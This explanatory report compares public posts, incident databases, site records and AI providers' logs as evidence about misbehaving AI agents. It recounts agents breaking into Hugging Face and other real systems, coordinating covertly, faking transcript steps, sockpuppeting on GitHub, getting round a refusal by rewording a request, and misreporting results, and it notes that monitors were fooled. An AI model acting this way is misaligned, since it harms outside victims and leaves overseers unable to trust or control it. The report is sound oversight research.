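The Observatory picks up many incidents that never reach the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from published reports, had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. The database added 101 numbered incidents for August to October 2025, some of which had happened earlier (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*). By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697, so it had been adding about 40 incidents a month, across every kind of harm involving AI.

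The two sources also collect different kinds of incidents. About half the incidents in the database involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and fraud makes up a growing share. Newspapers are unlikely to report on a coding agent that lies about saving a file. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies nearly all of the database's AI system failures as a lack of capability or robustness, while the Observatory might call a similar failure scheming-related. Comparing the totals is therefore a poor way to judge which problem is more common.

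A database that relies on news can also count many events as one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 18,100 incidents and hazards drawn from news data. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the Observatory's whole July count as a single incident. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the explanation of its label.

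Published accounts have an advantage over screenshots because they can supply the background. Both the Observatory and the AI Incident Database include a case in which Claude Code destroyed a teaching site's online infrastructure and two and a half years of students' work. The database holds the owner's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), which reports that Claude had advised against the shared set-up that put the site at risk. Someone who saw only the destructive command would think worse of the agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions or consequences may explain this case and other serious losses better than scheming does.

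News reports can also cover people harmed by someone else's agent. These people rarely have a copy of the conversation, so the Observatory is likely to miss the harm unless they write about it themselves, as Shambaugh did.

### The missing denominator

Posted conversations are good evidence that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, provided someone checks each case, and they help show what forms it takes. In one incident, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video, was refused, and reworded the request as help for people with hearing impairments. In another, Gemini was supposed to only plan changes, but reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make them. The study also found cases where models mistakenly treated a real user's request as a test, which researchers could now investigate in experiments.

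The posts can't show how often agents misbehave. That would require knowing the number of tasks in which an agent could have misbehaved, including those that went well. If people ran 10 million agent tasks in the study's last month, the 319 incidents from that month amount to about 32 per million tasks. If they ran a billion, the figure is 0.3 per million. Either rate would cover only reported incidents.

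The count can't be used to rank models either, because it has no denominator. A product that millions of developers use may generate more reports than a worse one with few users. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, so the reporters aren't typical users. The search also covered only X and used English keywords, and many companies forbid staff from sharing internal conversations.

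The missing cases are a particular problem for a study of covert behaviour, because users can only post deception they have discovered. One user reported that Grok had invented review queues and ticket numbers for months before admitting they didn't exist. An agent that successfully hid its actions would not appear in the count, so the count could fall because agents had become better at concealment.

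Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Such reports can reveal a danger that trials missed, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people took the medicine. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of that number is mostly in providers' records, and the researchers say that developers' internal monitoring could supply the missing rates. That monitoring couldn't cover open models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and the spread of agents make independent incident reporting urgent.

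## What only the provider's logs can show

Provider logs could supply some of those missing rates and can also be used to check outside observers' conclusions. The best case for such a check so far is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, because the company published its findings before anyone had established that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

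Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had worked out which credentials the attacker touched and which activity was a decoy. It thought the harness was built for security research. It didn't know which model the system used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

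Both suggestions were wrong. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so Hugging Face couldn't have had examples of the prototype's behaviour to compare with the attack.

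Even the count of actions depended on the attacker's logs, which most victims never see. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base, then matched them with its platform's records. That produced a count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Unit 42 was similarly lucky when an attacker's agent exposed its workspace to the internet.

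Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

OpenAI had records of the attack all along but didn't connect them with Hugging Face until July 20. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, and testing resumed on July 7. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's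 data was affected.

A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server, so it had a clue to the attack's source.

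### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first explained the attack as a search for answers to the ExploitGym test, in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw. Hugging Face's timeline gives the same motive. A longer review of the logs led to a different explanation.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three found that about 1,200 agents were leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased prototype.

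Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. They had already found a way to generate correct answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI didn't check transcripts this way, and the answers would have passed.

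Under either explanation, an observer at Hugging Face would have seen agents searching for files about the test. The explanations differ in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

The transcripts also show that many of the agents took orders from other agents, though no person told them to attack Hugging Face and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Hugging Face had reported a single agent system, which was reasonable given what it could see.

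### Break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. The instructions said the test had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

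By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which protected other users without anyone having to identify an AI agent as its source.

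The three incidents show that a count based on victims' reports can miss break-ins, including some by agents that weren't trying to hide from the victim. Three incidents are too few to show how often victims miss such attacks.

Anthropic's review also gives the total number of runs, which screenshots on X don't show. Six out of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. That rate comes only from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so it is very weak evidence about how Claude behaves when people use it to write code or book travel.

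In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of connected runs that its earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Outsiders can't tell how many milder cases it found.

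Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the logs. Claude kept writing that the real systems were part of a simulation, so Anthropic's first report said that Claude had believed this. But in the PyPI incident, the evidence against a simulation was strong. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points within it. Claude acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

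This kind of experiment needs both the transcript and the model, and a victim has neither. Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts from OpenAI's incident but couldn't run the prototype, so they couldn't test its stated reasons this way.

### An argument on GitHub

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the agents in another July incident and had their full transcripts, although it doesn't make the models it tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

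That is a far higher rate than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two reviews counted different things. Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, mostly in tests that were supposed to be offline. AISI also counted failed attempts and lesser breaches, and its figure comes from a single exercise in which some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. The agent had found the developer's domain name in its test environment and wrongly concluded that infecting the project would help it complete the exercise. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes what happened on the public page. Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned the project's maintainer that the code would install malware. The agent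 changed the code, argued with him and then used a second account to post a favourable review of its own work.

Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. The two accounts made him doubt himself, so he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it. He concluded that he had been right, and the maintainer refused the change. He and the maintainer couldn't have answered most of the five questions about the visitor, but they didn't need to, because the code was malicious whoever had written it.

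An observer studying the agents from GitHub's public pages would have had trouble. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents in different runs also shared accounts, because one had left the others instructions for reusing them. Counting accounts would therefore have given the wrong number of agents. Carrier Management (2026) reports that GitHub suspended the fake personas under its rules on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

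AISI got its first warning from its network rather than from the transcripts, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs, using automated transcript scans and expert checks, to find out what else the agents had done. The analysis so far has found mixed evidence on whether the agent knew that its targets were real.

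### Ordinary use and misuse

Provider records of everyday use can help show how closely people supervise their agents, which post timing on Moltbook couldn't settle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. New users let Claude Code work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Half of Claude Code's turns, meaning the work between one human message and the next, lasted less than about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

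The evidence was weaker for agents that customers had built. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer. Claude made these judgements from individual requests, and Anthropic couldn't reliably group the requests into sessions. The provider also might not see whether a customer's software asked a person for approval. The study is nearly a year old, and agents can now work on much longer tasks.

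*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a similar study by Perplexity of what people want from a browsing agent, draws on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet and its assistant. Productivity and learning made up 57% of requests for the agent to act, and 55% of requests were for personal rather than professional or educational purposes. A shop that Comet visits can record the clicks but has no good way to tell whether the customer is buying for an employer or comparing prices for a school project. These shares describe only one company's early users and depend on the categories the company chose.

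Providers also publish threat reports about accounts they have caught. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. No target could have measured this from its own network. But the report included none of the network addresses or file signatures that security teams normally use to check such claims, so other investigators had to take most of it on trust.

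Prompts can expose a deception that misleads everyone else, as in the case of the International Burke Institute. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That number depends on how many networks OpenAI detected and chose to publish, as well as on the amount of misuse, and it can't show how many the company missed.

### Three kinds of evidence compared

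The table shows how well each kind of evidence answers the five questions an observer has about a suspicious visitor or account. "Public traces" are posts, code and anything else anyone can collect. "Site or platform records" are the logs, connection data and account details that the site's operator holds.

| Question | Public traces | Site or platform records | Provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it automated? | Sometimes, from nonstop activity or very fast posting | Often, from connection, browser and behaviour, with some false alarms | Usually, if it uses the provider's model |
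| Is a language model driving it? | Occasionally, from a stray refusal or error message | Often in tests, if the detector has seen similar agents | Yes, for the steps that call the model |
| Which product or model is it? | The product, if it signs its work; rarely the model | The product in tests; the model mainly in a known harness or a decoy | The model, yes; the product if the provider makes it or can recognise it |
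| Who runs it? | Rarely, without a leak or a mistake | An account and an IP address, perhaps false or shared | An account and payment details, perhaps stolen or a reseller's |
| Does it act alone? | Weak hints from timing and style | Slightly better hints, from logins and exact times | The instructions sent to the model, but not always who wrote them |

Provider logs have the greatest advantage in the last row, but even there they can be incomplete. If the harness sent the personality file with each task, MJ Rathbun's provider would have received the line "Don't stand down". If the line was added in a session with another company's model, though, the provider's log might not have shown whether the operator or the agent added it.

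A site has better evidence than the provider about some things. OpenAI knew that its agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, but Hugging Face knew which ones it had replaced and what else had happened on its servers.

### What the logs miss

No provider has logs when someone runs an open-weight model on their own equipment. This is a large gap in the study of attackers, who have good reason to prefer such models. The ARTEX installations that investigators examined, for example, ran mostly on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Only the operator of a privately run agent has a record of its prompts, and outsiders can read that record only if the operator leaves it exposed.

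Resold access can make a provider's account records misleading. If a reseller buys access and passes on its customers' requests, the account and payment details are the reseller's. One account may then contain the work of hundreds of unrelated people, and a provider that treated them as one operator would make the same mistake as a website that treats a shared IP address as one visitor. Records for stolen accounts can also mislead, because the name on the account is the victim's.

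An operator can also switch between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, so that none of them sees enough of a task to recognise it. A request to one company to find bugs in a program looks ordinary, and so does a later request to another for help sending files. Providers would have to combine their records to see the whole plan, which would mean sharing private conversations with competitors.

The provider sees only part of what happens after a model issues a command. The harness sends back a result, but it may be incomplete, and the agent may misreport it. Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its success to the Chinese group, sometimes claiming credentials that didn't work, so a count of successful attacks based on its summaries would have been too high. Claude made the opposite error in the PyPI case, where it took the real systems that installed its package to be part of the exercise.

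Agents can falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues report that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked steps, where the transcript showed one command but the agent ran another. The agents were testing ways to fool the scorer. The fakes they found were all small and easy to spot, but the researchers might have missed better ones. Detection researchers tend to treat provider logs as ground truth when they evaluate outside methods, but this finding shows that the logs need checking too.

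Another model reading the logs won't necessarily catch such problems. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in an agent's reasoning. These would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitors also accepted the agent's written argument that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious failures in considerable detail. Anthropic also released a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident, though at first it held back transcripts of the other incidents to protect the organisations affected. A developer that doesn't search its logs won't find failures to disclose, so the lack of a report from another developer is no evidence that its agents behaved better. Providers also have good reason to keep much of the remaining material private, since logs of ordinary use contain people's work, health questions and passwords.

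### Letting outsiders read the logs

Letting independent researchers see the evidence can make such reports more trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026, and the access they got affected what they could conclude. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

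The researchers couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used about $400,000 in free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

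OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the researchers couldn't say why the company had missed the earlier warnings. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private version. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and that they paraphrased some of the rest. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

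A reader can't check that statement, but it is more informative than silence, because the researchers could have said that something important was missing. They took no payment apart from the credits, but they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

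Access became more regular in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

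These arrangements are for studying a company's models and how it manages them. A website owner who wants to know whose agent visited last night still has to ask the provider, which may not know or be free to say.
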